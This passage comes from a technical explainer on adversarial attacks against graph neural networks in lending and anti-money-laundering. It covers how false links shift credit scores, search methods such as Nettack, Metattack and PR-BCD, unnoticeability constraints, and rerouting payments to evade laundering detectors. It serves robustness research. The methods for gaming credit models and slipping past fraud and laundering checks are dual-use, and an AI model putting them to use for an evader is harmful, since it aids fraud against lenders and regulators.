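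Training gives each model different weights, so the sum is not necessarily the most dangerous rule in practice. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) found that GNNs that use a mean were more vulnerable than those that use a sum or a maximum.

EWS-GCN, the bank model from Sukharev and colleagues, weights each link by its share of the client's total activation, where a link's activation is the number that the model computes from its transfers. If the existing links have a total activation of $R$ and a new link has activation $r$, the weighted average changes by

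$$\Delta = \frac{r(v-m)}{R+r}$$

This is the earlier formula with activation in place of the number of links. If four existing links each have activation 1 and one new link has activation 4, the new link gets half of the weight, the same share that four new links with activation 1 would get together. The average falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the invented lender's prediction falls from 60% to about 31%.

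Having many neighbours protects a client less in EWS-GCN than under a plain average, because EWS-GCN sets negative activations to zero. A client with 100 neighbours might have only three with non-zero weight in a given channel. If those three have activation 1, the same new link gets four sevenths of the weight, and the prediction falls to about 27%.

Sending ever larger sums would not increase the activation without limit. The encoder that processes the transfers is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which keeps 60 numbers as its state. After each transfer, it updates every number by

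$$h_t = (1-z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t$$

where $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1. The candidate value $\tilde{h}_t$ is the output of the tanh function, so it lies between −1 and 1. If the state starts at zero, as it usually does, every later value is an average of numbers between −1 and 1 and stays in that range. The activation in channel $k$ is a weighted sum of the 60 final values, so it can't exceed

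$$\sum_{q=1}^{60} \left|W_{E,qk}\right|$$

where $W_E$ is the model's table of learned weights for links. Sukharev and colleagues do not state this bound. It follows from the standard GRU formula, if the model uses the final state as its encoding. It also limits only the activation, not the new link's share of the weight. If all the existing links have activations close to zero, a modest new one can still take nearly everything.

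### Links two steps away

The client doesn't have to be at either end of the new link. Suppose that his neighbour $j$, who has $d_j$ neighbours with an average signal of $m_j$, gains one more with signal $v$. After two rounds of plain averaging, the client's own number changes by

$$\frac{v-m_j}{d_i(d_j+1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the client's degree. In the invented example, let one of his four neighbours, who also has four neighbours averaging 0.6, add the two safe links in his place. That neighbour's average falls by 0.2 and the client's second-round number by a quarter of this, so predicted default falls from 60% to about 55%. In the bank graph used for EWS-GCN, where the average degree is close to 100, one new client two steps away would have a weight of only about 1 in 10,000 under plain averaging.

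An attacker can help many people with the same change. If 30 applicants share a neighbour, adding two safe links to that neighbour improves all 30 scores a little.

*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) proves that a link attached directly to the target does more damage than one further away. The proof is for a simplified two-layer GNN without the usual non-linear functions, on a graph where similar nodes tend to connect.

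### How far the client's own data limits the effect

Most models also use the client's own record. If that record has weight $w$ and the neighbours' average has weight $1-w$, the effect of new links shrinks from $\Delta$ to $(1-w)\Delta$. With $w=0.5$, the client with four neighbours who starts at 60% would fall to 50% instead of 40%.

Models differ in how much weight they give a client's own data. A GCN counts the client as one of his own neighbours. If it took a plain average, his own data would have a weight of $1/(d+1)$, which is a fifth for a client with four neighbours and about 1% for a client with 100. A single false link hardly changes the score of the well-connected client, but his own record has little effect on it either.

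GraphSAGE, another common GNN, has separate learned weights for the client's own data and for the neighbours' average, so training can give the client's own data much more influence. Zhu and colleagues prove, again for their simplified model, that a harmful change does less damage when a node's own data has more weight than it would if it were treated as just another neighbour's.

EWS-GCN uses another GRU to merge the client's old description with the neighbours' data. The GRU computes a gate, partly from the neighbours' data, that sets how much of the old description to keep. New links could therefore change how much the client's own record counts, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that record a minimum weight.

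Zhu and colleagues also tested trained models with Nettack, a program that searches for harmful changes. They attacked 60 randomly chosen nodes at a time, allowed each node as many link changes as it had neighbours, and retrained the models on the altered graph. On the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the model predicts a paper's topic. FB100 is a Facebook network with two classes. The table gives the percentage of attacked nodes that each model classified correctly before and after the attack.

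| Graph | GCN | GraphSAGE | APPNP | Network without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.8 → 18.3 | 82.2 → 36.7 | 72.2 → 58.3 | 64.4 |
| Citeseer | 72.8 → 20.6 | 70.6 → 31.7 | 68.3 → 56.1 | 70.6 |
| Pubmed | 85.0 → 5.6 | 84.4 → 33.3 | 86.7 → 79.4 | 86.1 |
| FB100 | 56.1 → 0.0 | 60.0 → 33.9 | 58.9 → 36.7 | 57.8 |

APPNP first makes a prediction from each node's own data, then repeatedly mixes in the neighbours' predictions, giving some weight to the original each time. It held up best of these three GNNs. But keeping a node's own data separate isn't enough to withstand the attack, because GPR-GNN also does this, with learned weights for each step, and its accuracy fell to 21.7% on Cora and 2.8% on FB100. After the attack, the network that doesn't use links beat all of these GNNs on every graph in the table. However, the attack budget was generous, allowing the attacker to roughly double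 a node's links.

### Similarity makes links useful and exploitable

Links help to predict default because linked clients tend to resemble each other, which network researchers call homophily. In the invented model, the number 4 in front of the average reflects how much a neighbour's record reveals about the client. If linked clients were no more alike than strangers, training would push that number towards zero. False links would then have no effect, but the lender would also have no reason to use real ones. A model that has learned to use real links gives the same weight to a false link that looks like them.

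Homophily also widens the gap between $v$ and $m$. Risky clients tend to have risky neighbours, so $m$ is high for many of the people who most want a better score, and a safe stranger's value is far from it. Zhu and colleagues similarly prove that, when similar nodes tend to connect, a single change can harm a prediction only by connecting nodes of different classes or removing a link between nodes of the same class.

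The strength of homophily in a citation graph such as Cora is hard to compare with that in a client graph. About 80% of the links in Cora join papers on the same topic, far more than if the links were random, since there are seven topics. But if 5% of a bank's clients default, about 90% of random links would join two clients with the same outcome, because most clients repay. The Korean finding that firms default more often when a trading partner has defaulted is a better sign of homophily.

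### Adding links compared with removing them

If a client removes $k$ neighbours with signal $v$, the average changes by $k(m-v)/(d-k)$. Suppose the invented client's four neighbours have signals of 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Removing the riskiest lowers his predicted default from 60% to about 47%, while adding one person with signal 0 lowers it to about 48%. Adding a link is therefore not inherently more effective than removing one, but he can remove only the neighbours he has, whereas he might be able to add any of thousands of people. If all four neighbours had a signal of 0.6, removing one would not change the average.

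In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a two-layer GCN on Cora and Citeseer, then tried every possible change to a single link of every node. Adding one link could change the predicted class of 79.57% of the nodes in Cora and 84.66% in Citeseer. Removing one could do so for only 14.26% and 13.77%. Allowing either kind of change gave the same totals as additions alone, so no node was vulnerable only to a removal.

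Chen and colleagues explain the result with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad inputs that can move an output arbitrarily far. For a mean of $n$ values it is $1/(n+1)$, because a single extreme value added to the data can move the mean any distance. For a median it is one half, which is why some defences use medians. Removing some of the values has only a bounded effect. But the argument assumes that values can be arbitrarily large, and a share of late bills can't exceed 1. For such data, $\Delta$ is a better guide to the damage than the breakdown point.

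The percentages from Cora and Citeseer do not apply to credit. Chen and colleagues tried thousands of links per node with full access to the model, which no borrower can do. They also counted any wrong topic as a success, while a borrower specifically needs a lower predicted risk of default.

In other experiments, too, adding links was mostly a stronger attack than removing them. When Zhu and colleagues limited Nettack to one change per node, at least 99% of its successful changes on each of their five graphs were additions. According to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), the strongest attacks on models with defences also mostly add links.

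Chanda, Gheshlaghi and Soltani (2023) compared mixtures of added and removed links in *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*. For a GCN on CiteSeer, the error rate rose from 28.3% to 51.7% when most changes were additions and to 39.6% when most were removals. For GraphSAGE on Cora, the two mixtures differed by only one percentage point. Chanda and colleagues report that the mixture with more additions changed the number of links by less than 5%, and the one with more removals changed it by much more. These are net changes, so adding 100 links and removing 90 counts as a change of 10, and the two mixtures weren't compared at the same number of changes.

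Outside GNNs, removing links sometimes does more harm than adding them. Examples come from node embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe each node's position in a graph. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* (2022), additions did more harm to node classification at one budget, but removals were marginally more harmful in some experiments. In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018), removals did more harm when the task was to predict missing links.

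*GUARD* (2022) also argues against worrying about link removals, because a GCN that loses all of a node's links must at worst rely on the node's own data. This is only partly reassuring in credit, since a borrower with a poor network and a decent record of his own might want that result, although a model could also have learned to treat a lack of links as a bad sign.

The number of changed links alone is a poor guide to the harm. *Revisiting Edge Perturbation for Graph Neural Network in Graph Data Augmentation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods of altering the same share of links, one meant to improve a GCN and one meant to damage it. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the GCN was far more accurate with the first method.

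None of these experiments used a lender's model. The formulas imply that a new link changes a client's score less when the client already has many links, and that the change also depends on the aggregation rule and the transfer weights, but the experiments did not measure these effects in credit.

### Clients with few links and clients with many

Cora has about four neighbours per node, like the client in the invented example, and Citeseer has slightly fewer. Both are much closer to DGraph's emergency contact graph, with just over two per user, than to the bank's transfer graph, with nearly 100. If an averaging model treats its inputs the same way everywhere, one false contact should change a score much more than one false transfer.

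In the 2018 work on node embeddings, nodes in Cora with few links were easier to misclassify, even though the attack could make more changes to well-connected nodes. Each target was allowed three more changes than it had links. The same pattern would also be expected if a model simply averaged neighbours' data. If all the changes are additions, new neighbours make up 80% of all neighbours for a node that had one link and about 51% for a node that had 100. The result matches this explanation only loosely, because these embeddings do not average neighbours' data.

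A node with many neighbours can still be vulnerable. One of the nodes in Cora whose predicted class Chen and colleagues changed with a single link had 12 neighbours, and every node within two steps of it belonged to the same class as it did.

The degree of the new neighbour can matter as well. A GCN does not use a plain average but weights the link between $u$ and $v$ by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_u||\mathcal{N}_v|}}$$

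where each group of neighbours includes the node itself. For a client with four neighbours, a newcomer with one other link gets almost six times the weight of a newcomer with 100 others. This may explain why Nettack, which plans its changes on a simplified GCN, almost always chose partners with one or two links in FB100 and in a patent network, and never one with more than five.

*Structack* (2021) found that adding links between nodes with few existing links reduced a GCN's accuracy more than adding them between nodes with many, and that linking distant nodes reduced it more than linking nearby ones. In a lender's GCN, a link to a newly opened account could therefore affect a client's score more than a link to an old business with hundreds of partners. A model that takes a plain average of neighbours would give the two equal weight, and EWS-GCN would weight them by their transfers.

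Whether attacks favour low-degree nodes depends on the model and the attacker's aim. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* describes attacks on SVD-GCN, a defence that keeps only the strongest patterns in the graph. These attacks connect nodes of very high degree because those nodes dominate the patterns. Where a model classifies whole graphs, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) notes that a change at a well-connected node is likely to spread to more of the other nodes. A ring of borrowers could gain more from a shared neighbour with many links than from an account with few links that helps only one of them.

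## How do researchers find the most damaging changes to a graph?

Researchers usually treat the search as an optimisation problem. Let $A$ be a table with a 1 wherever two clients share a link and a 0 everywhere else, let $X$ hold the clients' own data, and let $f_\theta$ be a model with weights $\theta$. In essence, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, write the problem as

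$$\max_{\tilde{A}\,:\,\|\tilde{A}-A\|_0 \le B}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{A},X)\big)$$

$\tilde{A}$ is the altered table, and the condition under "max" sets a budget of at most $B$ changed links. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ rises as the model's predictions get worse. The attacker tries to raise the loss for one node in a local attack, and for many nodes under one shared budget in a global attack. A loan applicant would want a local attack that makes him look less risky.

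Testing every possible set of changes is impractical even for a small lender's graph. With 1,000 clients, an attacker could add or remove a link between any of 499,500 pairs. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ ways to choose five pairs, so a computer that tested a billion graphs per second would need roughly eight billion years. If the attacker can change only one client's links, there are 999 pairs and about 8 trillion ways to choose five, which the same computer could test in a little over two hours. But in a graph with 100 million clients, there are about $8 \times 10^{37}$ ways to choose five of one client's pairs. The methods below replace the full search with one that takes less computation, but none of them guarantees that it finds the most damaging change.

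### Nettack: one change at a time

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) introduced Nettack, the program that Zhu and colleagues used to compare GNNs, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. Nettack distinguishes the target, the node whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, whose links and data they can change. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node, while in an influencer attack, the attacker can change only nodes other than the target.

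Nettack plans its changes on a substitute, a two-layer GCN without the usual non-linear functions. The substitute's output is $\hat{A}^2XW$, where $\hat{A}$ is the table of links with the GCN's weighting and $W$ is a table of learned weights. For a client $i$ whom the model expects to default, the quantity to maximise would be

$$[\hat{A}^2XW]_{i,\text{repay}} - [\hat{A}^2XW]_{i,\text{default}}$$

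Once this value is positive, the substitute predicts repayment. Nettack evaluates every allowed single change, makes the best one, and repeats this on the altered graph until it has used up its budget of changes. Making five changes in a graph of 1,000 clients takes about 2.5 million evaluations. Each evaluation takes little compute, because only nodes within two steps affect the target's prediction, and a formula updates the relevant entries of $\hat{A}^2$ without recomputing the whole table.

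A greedy search always takes the best next step, so it can miss changes that work only in combination. For example, if a model uses only the risk of a client's riskiest neighbour and two neighbours tie for riskiest, removing either link alone has no effect. A greedy search therefore picks neither removal, even though removing both links would change the prediction.

In the main experiments, the attacker knows the whole graph and all the node data, but not the model under attack. Zügner and colleagues chose 40 target nodes in each graph, all correctly classified by the substitute model. They allowed the attacker two more changes than the target had links, then trained a new GCN on the altered graph. The table gives the percentage of targets that this GCN classified correctly. Cora-ML is a version of the Cora citation graph, and PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

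| Change to the graph | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Random links from the target to nodes of other classes | 61 | 60 | 36 |
| Nettack, direct | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Nettack, through five of the target's neighbours | 67 | 62 | 86 |

The direct attack made nearly every prediction wrong, although its budget again allowed it to more than double the target's links. The influencer attack was much weaker. An applicant who can only ask his friends to change their links is limited to the influencer attack.

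### Metattack: damaging the training data

Poisoning is harder to plan because the model's weights depend on the altered graph. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, therefore put one optimisation inside another. In the notation used above, their problem is

$$\max_{\tilde{A}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde{A},X)\big), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{A},X)\big)$$

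In the second part, the lender trains the model as usual, choosing the weights that best fit the graph he has. The attacker picks that graph knowing that this training will follow.

Their method, Metattack, relies on gradients. A gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if one entry of the table rose slightly. Training consists of many small updates to the weights, each of which depends on the graph, so Metattack traces the effect of every possible link back through all of them (100 in the experiments). If $g_{uv}$ is the resulting gradient for nodes $u$ and $v$, and $a_{uv}$ is 1 when they share a link and 0 when they don't, the score of a change is

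$$S(u,v) = g_{uv}\,(1-2a_{uv})$$

The bracket is 1 for a missing link and −1 for an existing one, so removing an existing link with a gradient of −3 scores +3. Metattack makes the change with the highest score, then repeats the calculation.

The attacker again needs the graph, the node data and the known labels, but not the real model. He doesn't know the labels of the remaining nodes, so he predicts them with his own model and tries to make the retrained model's predictions differ from his.

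Changes equal to 5% of the links raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs. On Citeseer, this made the GCN less accurate than a simple model that ignored links. A simple rule that removed random links within classes and added random links between them raised the error rate on Cora-ML only to 18.0%, even though it used the true labels of all nodes.

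Another experiment on Cora-ML changed a quarter of the links. A model trained on the original graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the altered one. But a model trained on the altered graph was only about 50% accurate, even on the original. A lender who deleted such links after training would therefore still have to retrain the model to undo the damage.

Metattack lowers accuracy across the whole graph, which would suit a saboteur better than a borrower.

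### Turning links into probabilities

Zügner and colleagues avoided gradients for changes to links because a link either exists or doesn't. In their tests, the gradient often poorly predicted the effect of adding or removing a whole link, and sometimes had the wrong sign. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) did use gradients in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, but let links be partly present during the search.

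Xu and colleagues give each pair of nodes a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability of adding or removing the link between them. If $s_i = 0.3$, a missing link enters the model with strength 0.3, and an existing link is reduced to strength 0.7. Because links can have fractional strength, projected gradient descent (PGD) can adjust all the numbers in small steps, in the direction that most increases the model's errors. The attacker must know the model's weights, the graph and the node data. A second version, for a model that retrains, alternates between updating the weights and updating the attack.

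After each adjustment, the probabilities may add up to more than the budget, or some may fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The projection replaces them with the closest permitted values. If $a_i$ is the value after the adjustment, the new value is

$$s_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ a_i - \mu)\big)$$

The same $\mu$ applies to every pair. It is zero if the values, after being clipped to between 0 and 1, add up to no more than the budget. Otherwise the program picks the $\mu$ that makes the sum equal to the budget.

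Suppose three possible changes have values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the budget is 1.5. The values add up to 2.2, which is 0.7 over budget. Subtracting a third of the excess, about 0.233, from each value gives 0.67, 0.57 and 0.27. If the values were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and the budget were 1, subtracting an equal share of the excess from each would make the last one negative. It becomes 0 instead, and the other two each drop by 0.35, to 0.55 and 0.45.

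The search produces probabilities, but each link in a graph must be either present or absent. The program therefore makes the change for each pair at random with probability $s_i$, and repeats this for all pairs many times. It discards draws that exceed the budget and keeps the most damaging of the rest. In the example with 0.67, 0.57 and 0.27, a budget of 1.5 allows only one whole change. About half of the draws contain two or three changes, so the program discards them. Roughly 21% contain only the first change, 14% only the second and 4% only the third, and the remaining 11% contain none.

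The weak point is converting fractional links to whole ones. A model may respond differently to two half-strength links than to one real link, so changes that looked damaging during the search can turn out to be less so. Testing many draws on the model helps, and Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring this error.

### PR-BCD: the same search on large graphs

Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs a number for every pair of nodes. For PubMed, a citation graph with fewer than 20,000 nodes, an attack of this kind takes about 20 GB of memory. For a graph of 111 million scientific papers, the table of links alone would take about 49 million GB if it included a zero for every pair of papers without a link.

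Geisler and colleagues use projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which makes memory use depend on the size of a block of pairs instead of the total number of pairs. The program picks a random block, gives each pair in it a probability of zero, and then does the same gradient step and projection as PGD within that block. It keeps the pairs whose probabilities have grown and replaces the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the block has non-zero probabilities, it drops the lowest so that half of the block is new. After a set number of rounds, it stops replacing pairs, refines the remaining probabilities and draws actual links from them.

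Most pairs in a large graph never enter a block. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* describes an attack on a graph of 169,000 papers that uses blocks of a million pairs, or about one in every 14,000 pairs in the graph. The method still works because an attacker doesn't need to find the most damaging link if many others are nearly as damaging.

On Cora-ML, PR-BCD was slightly stronger than Nettack against all the models tested. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the links reduced the accuracy of an ordinary GNN to below 60%, roughly the level of a neural network that doesn't use links. A local attack on the graph of 111 million papers needed only 11 GB of memory. That graph is about as large as the transfer graph behind EWS-GCN, so the size of a bank's graph no longer prevents this kind of test. However, the attacked model was PPRGo, a GNN that is designed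 for very large graphs and combines data in one step with precomputed weights.

The choice of loss also matters when many nodes share a budget. The usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding the attack for making wrong predictions even more wrong. Geisler and colleagues found that attacks using it used up much of the budget on nodes the model already misclassified. A loss that favours nodes close to the decision boundary often doubled the damage. A lender that tests its model with the wrong loss could therefore greatly overestimate the model's safety.

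PR-BCD needs full access to the model, the graph and the labels. It also needs gradients, which a combined model such as Yang and Vasistha's doesn't directly provide, because LightGBM's decision trees make the final prediction. Because PR-BCD's search is approximate, the accuracy that remains after its attack is only an upper limit on what would remain after the worst possible attack.

Nettack and Metattack are still useful for comparison, but they are now fairly old search methods. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, credit them with establishing the standard threat model, in which an attacker makes a limited number of changes and uses the model's loss to choose them. For their own tests, the researchers instead adapt PGD and PR-BCD to graphs with repeated payments. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023)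 extends PR-BCD to poisoning.

### Attacks without access to the model

A black-box attacker can train a substitute model on the data he has and plan the attack on it, hoping that the changes also fool the real model. Nettack and Metattack both do this. Nettack's direct changes also worked against quite different models. One was DeepWalk, which learns a description of each node from random walks through the graph. On Cora-ML, the changes cut the share of targets it classified correctly from 82% to 2%.

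An attack can be weaker when the substitute differs from the real model. SGA, which plans its changes on a simplified GNN called SGC, succeeded against 83% of targets on the graph of 169,000 papers when the real model was also an SGC, but only 58% when it was a GCN. PR-BCD, which had direct access to each model, succeeded against 91% and 92% of targets. Both attacks could change up to a quarter as many links as the target had. Some of PR-BCD's advantage may come from considering any node as a partner, since SGA considers only part of the graph.

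Other black-box attacks query the real model for predictions. Liu and colleagues describe two where the attacker sees only the predicted label, much as an applicant sees only an approval or a refusal. Dai and colleagues (2018) instead used reinforcement learning to train a program, rewarding it for successful changes. According to Geisler and colleagues, that attack ran on a graph of financial transactions with 2.5 million nodes but could delete only one link.

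### Adding new nodes

In an injection attack, the attacker chooses the new nodes' data as well as their links, so he doesn't have to find existing clients whose data would help his score. The budget usually limits the number of new nodes and the number of links each can have.

Two attacks from 2021 add new nodes to the graph. TDGIA, by Zou and colleagues, first selects existing nodes that look easy to influence, for example because they have few links, and connects the new nodes to them. It then optimises the new nodes' data using a substitute model. G-NIA, by Tao and colleagues, injects a single node. It trains a neural network to generate that node's data and links, so the trained network can attack another target without a new search. MonTi, designed to attack fraud detectors, plans injections for a group of fraudsters at once.

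An attacker would find it hard to choose a new client's data freely at a bank. A new client has to pass identity checks and starts with an almost empty record, and a convincing payment history takes months to build.

### What counts as unnoticeable?

An attack that anyone can spot is of little use, so many methods allow only changes that look normal. Nettack's main test concerns the degree distribution, that is, how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. It fits a power law, a common shape for such distributions, and compares two explanations: that the degrees in both graphs come from the same power law ($H_0$), or from two different ones ($H_1$). With $l$ for the log-likelihood, a measure of how well an explanation fits, the test requires

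$$\Lambda = 2\,l(H_1) - 2\,l(H_0) < 0.004$$

Two independent samples from the same power law would fail this test 95% of the time. An altered graph can pass far more easily because it is a copy of the original with a few changes. Adding five links to a bank graph with 10 billion would hardly affect $\Lambda$, even if they all belonged to a client who previously had only one link. Zügner and Günnemann used the same test and found that it did not significantly limit the damage from Metattack.

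Researchers don't agree on which properties of a graph an attack should preserve. Nettack avoids giving a node a combination of features that would be unusual in the data. Heijmans and colleagues penalise changes in the number of short payment loops, in which money returns to the sender after two or three transfers, because a monitor for money laundering might count them. Each measure covers only the check its designers had in mind, so a loan officer could still notice an attack by asking why an applicant received money from four strangers last week. An attack doesn't need to preserve the degree distribution if the lender never examines it.

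Zügner and Günnemann also compared the links that Metattack added to Cora-ML with the original ones. The added links were slightly more likely to join nodes that had few links and had been far apart, but nothing clearly distinguished them from the originals. But about 71% of all Metattack's changes were new links between papers on different topics. False links may therefore be easier to detect by comparing the nodes they join than by examining the graph's structure, at least where links normally join similar nodes.

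### Links with dates

The attacks described so far treat the graph as fixed, but every transfer has a date. Some models divide the data into snapshots, such as one graph per month, while others process a continuous stream of dated links, such as a bank's transfer log.

Dates limit what an attack can do. *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (2025) explains that information flows only along paths where the dates never get earlier from one link to the next. If Boris pays Anna in February and Dmitri pays Boris in March, information about Dmitri's payment can't reach Anna through the earlier transfer. A false link must be dated early enough to affect the prediction, and the date must look plausible.

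The same paper reviews earlier attacks. TGA chooses changes greedily within each snapshot but ignores how the snapshots depend on one another. TD-PGD extends projected gradient descent by adding up gradients across snapshots. Both need full access to the model. T-SPEAR adds links to the training data of models that process a stream, but it is designed to disrupt predictions about future links, not about nodes. Attacks based on reinforcement learning often produce erratic changes that are easy to detect.

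*LoReTTA* (2025) is a newer poisoning attack on streams. Its four constraints cover the number of links, plausible dates, the periods when each node is active, and the nodes' degrees. These are more relevant to a transfer log than Nettack's single test of the degree distribution, because a burst of payments from a dormant account could look normal in a graph without dates.

Borrowers can't make many of the changes these programs can, because transfers are dated. A borrower can't delete last year's transfer to an indebted friend or backdate a payment from a reliable friend, so he can only add transfers from now on.

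### How well do these attackers resemble a borrower?

Nettack's attacker nodes can represent a borrower who controls only his own links and perhaps those of a few friends, but PGD and PR-BCD can normally change the link between any two nodes in the graph unless the researcher restricts them. Most budgets also count every change equally, whereas a realistic budget for lending would weight changes by the type of link.

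The borrower knows even less. Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only part of Cora-ML, starting with the target's neighbours and moving outwards. Direct attacks still did significant damage with 10% of the graph, but influencer attacks needed 75%. That 10% was about 280 papers with all their data, whereas a borrower may know a few facts about a dozen friends. With access to 30% of the nodes, Metattack changed 10% of the links and raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 21.2% on Cora-ML, but only from 28.5% to 28.7% on Citeseer.

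Attackers also get little feedback, because an approval or refusal can at most halve the number of possibilities. Finding the best of 1,000 possible links would therefore take at least ten applications, even with a perfect strategy and a model that never changed.

White-box tests are still useful to lenders, who know their own models and want to find the weaknesses before anyone else does. Heijmans and colleagues attack money-laundering detectors with full knowledge of the model. They accept that real criminals may have less knowledge and control, but argue that this worst case gives a conservative estimate of how well a model would withstand weaker attackers. However, the success rate of a white-box attack is a poor estimate of how often borrowers would succeed.

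A borrower might also manage without searching for the most damaging changes. In the Nettack experiments, adding random links to nodes of other classes caused many errors, even though this method used no model. The attacker had to know the nodes' classes and be allowed many changes, but a borrower often has a rough idea of which acquaintances pay their debts. People who paid to be added to a stranger's credit card used a similar method, because they were buying a link to someone with a good record.

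## What have attacks on money-laundering and fraud detectors shown?

Money-laundering and fraud detection resemble default prediction in that a GNN must find a few bad cases among many ordinary ones, and somebody profits when it misses them. Two recent studies examined attacks on such detectors in detail. In one, launderers reroute payments between existing accounts, and in the other, a gang of fraudsters adds new nodes to the graph.

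### Moving one payment among several

Two accounts often exchange many payments, and a graph that keeps each payment as a separate link is called a multigraph. In the simulated bank data that Heijmans and colleagues used, more than half of the connected pairs of accounts had several payments in the same direction, and these pairs accounted for over 91% of all payments. The separate amounts and dates matter for detection because launderers often split a large sum into payments small enough to avoid a report to the authorities.

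The attacks described so far change an adjacency matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of nodes. Suppose that Anna paid Boris 50 in March and plans to pay him 5,000 in April, but sends the second payment to Clara instead. The entry for Anna and Boris is 1 either way, because she has still paid him once. If the table counted payments, the entry would be 1 instead of 2, but it wouldn't show whether the missing payment was the 50 or the 5,000.

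Heijmans and colleagues therefore use an incidence matrix, which has a row for each account and a column for each payment. In each column, the sender's entry is −1, the recipient's is 1 and the rest are 0. Moving a payment changes only that payment's column.

| Account | Payment 1 (50) | Payment 2 (5,000) | Payment 2 after rerouting | Payment 2 during the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
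| Boris | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Clara | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Dmitri | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The last column shows how the search uses fractions. Each payment $j$ has a probability $p_j$ of rerouting, and $Q_{ji}$ is the probability that account $i$ is the new recipient if the payment moves. The entry for account $i$ is then

$$\hat{B}_{ij} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } i \text{ is the sender} \\ 1-p_j & \text{if } i \text{ is the original recipient} \\ p_j\,Q_{ji} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

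In the example, $p_j$ is 0.4, and the new recipient would be Clara with probability 0.75 or Dmitri with probability 0.25. The rest of the search follows projected gradient descent, except that each random draw first chooses which payments to move and then where to send them.

This requires a GNN that uses the incidence matrix in its calculations. The original multigraph models process payments as a list, so they provide no gradient for moving a payment. Heijmans and colleagues rewrote two models to use the matrix: Multi-GIN, which sums the data from an account's payments, and Multi-PNA, which combines their mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation.

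The attack does not add or delete payments, or change who sends them. An earlier version of the work appears in Heijmans's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks*. Heijmans explains that a launderer can send future payments to someone else, but nobody can erase a settled payment from a bank's records.

A full search would need a probability for every combination of payment and possible recipient. One of the smaller graphs in the study, with 5.1 million payments and 515,000 accounts, would need about 2.6 trillion probabilities. The researchers therefore adapted PR-BCD, the block-by-block search described earlier, so that each block contains some of the payments and some of the possible recipients.

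### Preserving the number of short loops

Heijmans and colleagues penalise attacks that change the number of payment loops with two or three accounts, which a bank might monitor.

Let $A_{ij}$ be the number of payments from account $i$ to account $j$, and let $\phi$ replace every positive count with 1, so that ten payments from Anna to Boris count as one connection. The number of loops with $c$ accounts is

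$$N_c = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\phi(A)^c\big)}{c}$$

A diagonal entry of $\phi(A)^c$ counts the routes that leave an account and return to it after $c$ steps. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up these entries. The formula divides by $c$ because the trace counts a loop once from each of its accounts. It fails for loops of four or more steps, because it also counts money going back and forth twice between Anna and Boris as a loop of four.

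If $N'_c$ is the number of loops after the attack and $n$ is the number of accounts, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} = \frac{(N_2-N'_2)^2 + (N_3-N'_3)^2}{2n}$$

The search uses a smooth version of $\phi$ so that it can compute gradients. It minimises the attack loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to preserving the loops.

In a test that rerouted 10% of all payments, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.05 kept the number of loops much closer to its original value and hardly weakened the attack. The detector's average PR-AUC under attack rose only from 79.5% to 80.4%. Larger values of $\lambda$ weakened the attack further but preserved the loops only slightly better.

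The penalty covers only totals for the whole graph. If the attack destroys 50 loops in one place and creates 50 elsewhere, the penalty is zero, although a bank that counted loops for each account would see the change. The attack could also create a suspicious number of longer loops without penalty.

### A test with eleven artificial patterns

The first experiment used separate artificial graphs for training and testing, each with 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. Multi-GIN had to predict which of 11 patterns associated with laundering each account belonged to. Four patterns concern an account's number of incoming payments, outgoing payments, different senders or different recipients, and five are loops of two to six accounts. The other two are scatter-gather, in which money spreads out through several intermediaries and comes back together at one account, and the biclique, in which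 every account in one group pays every account in another.

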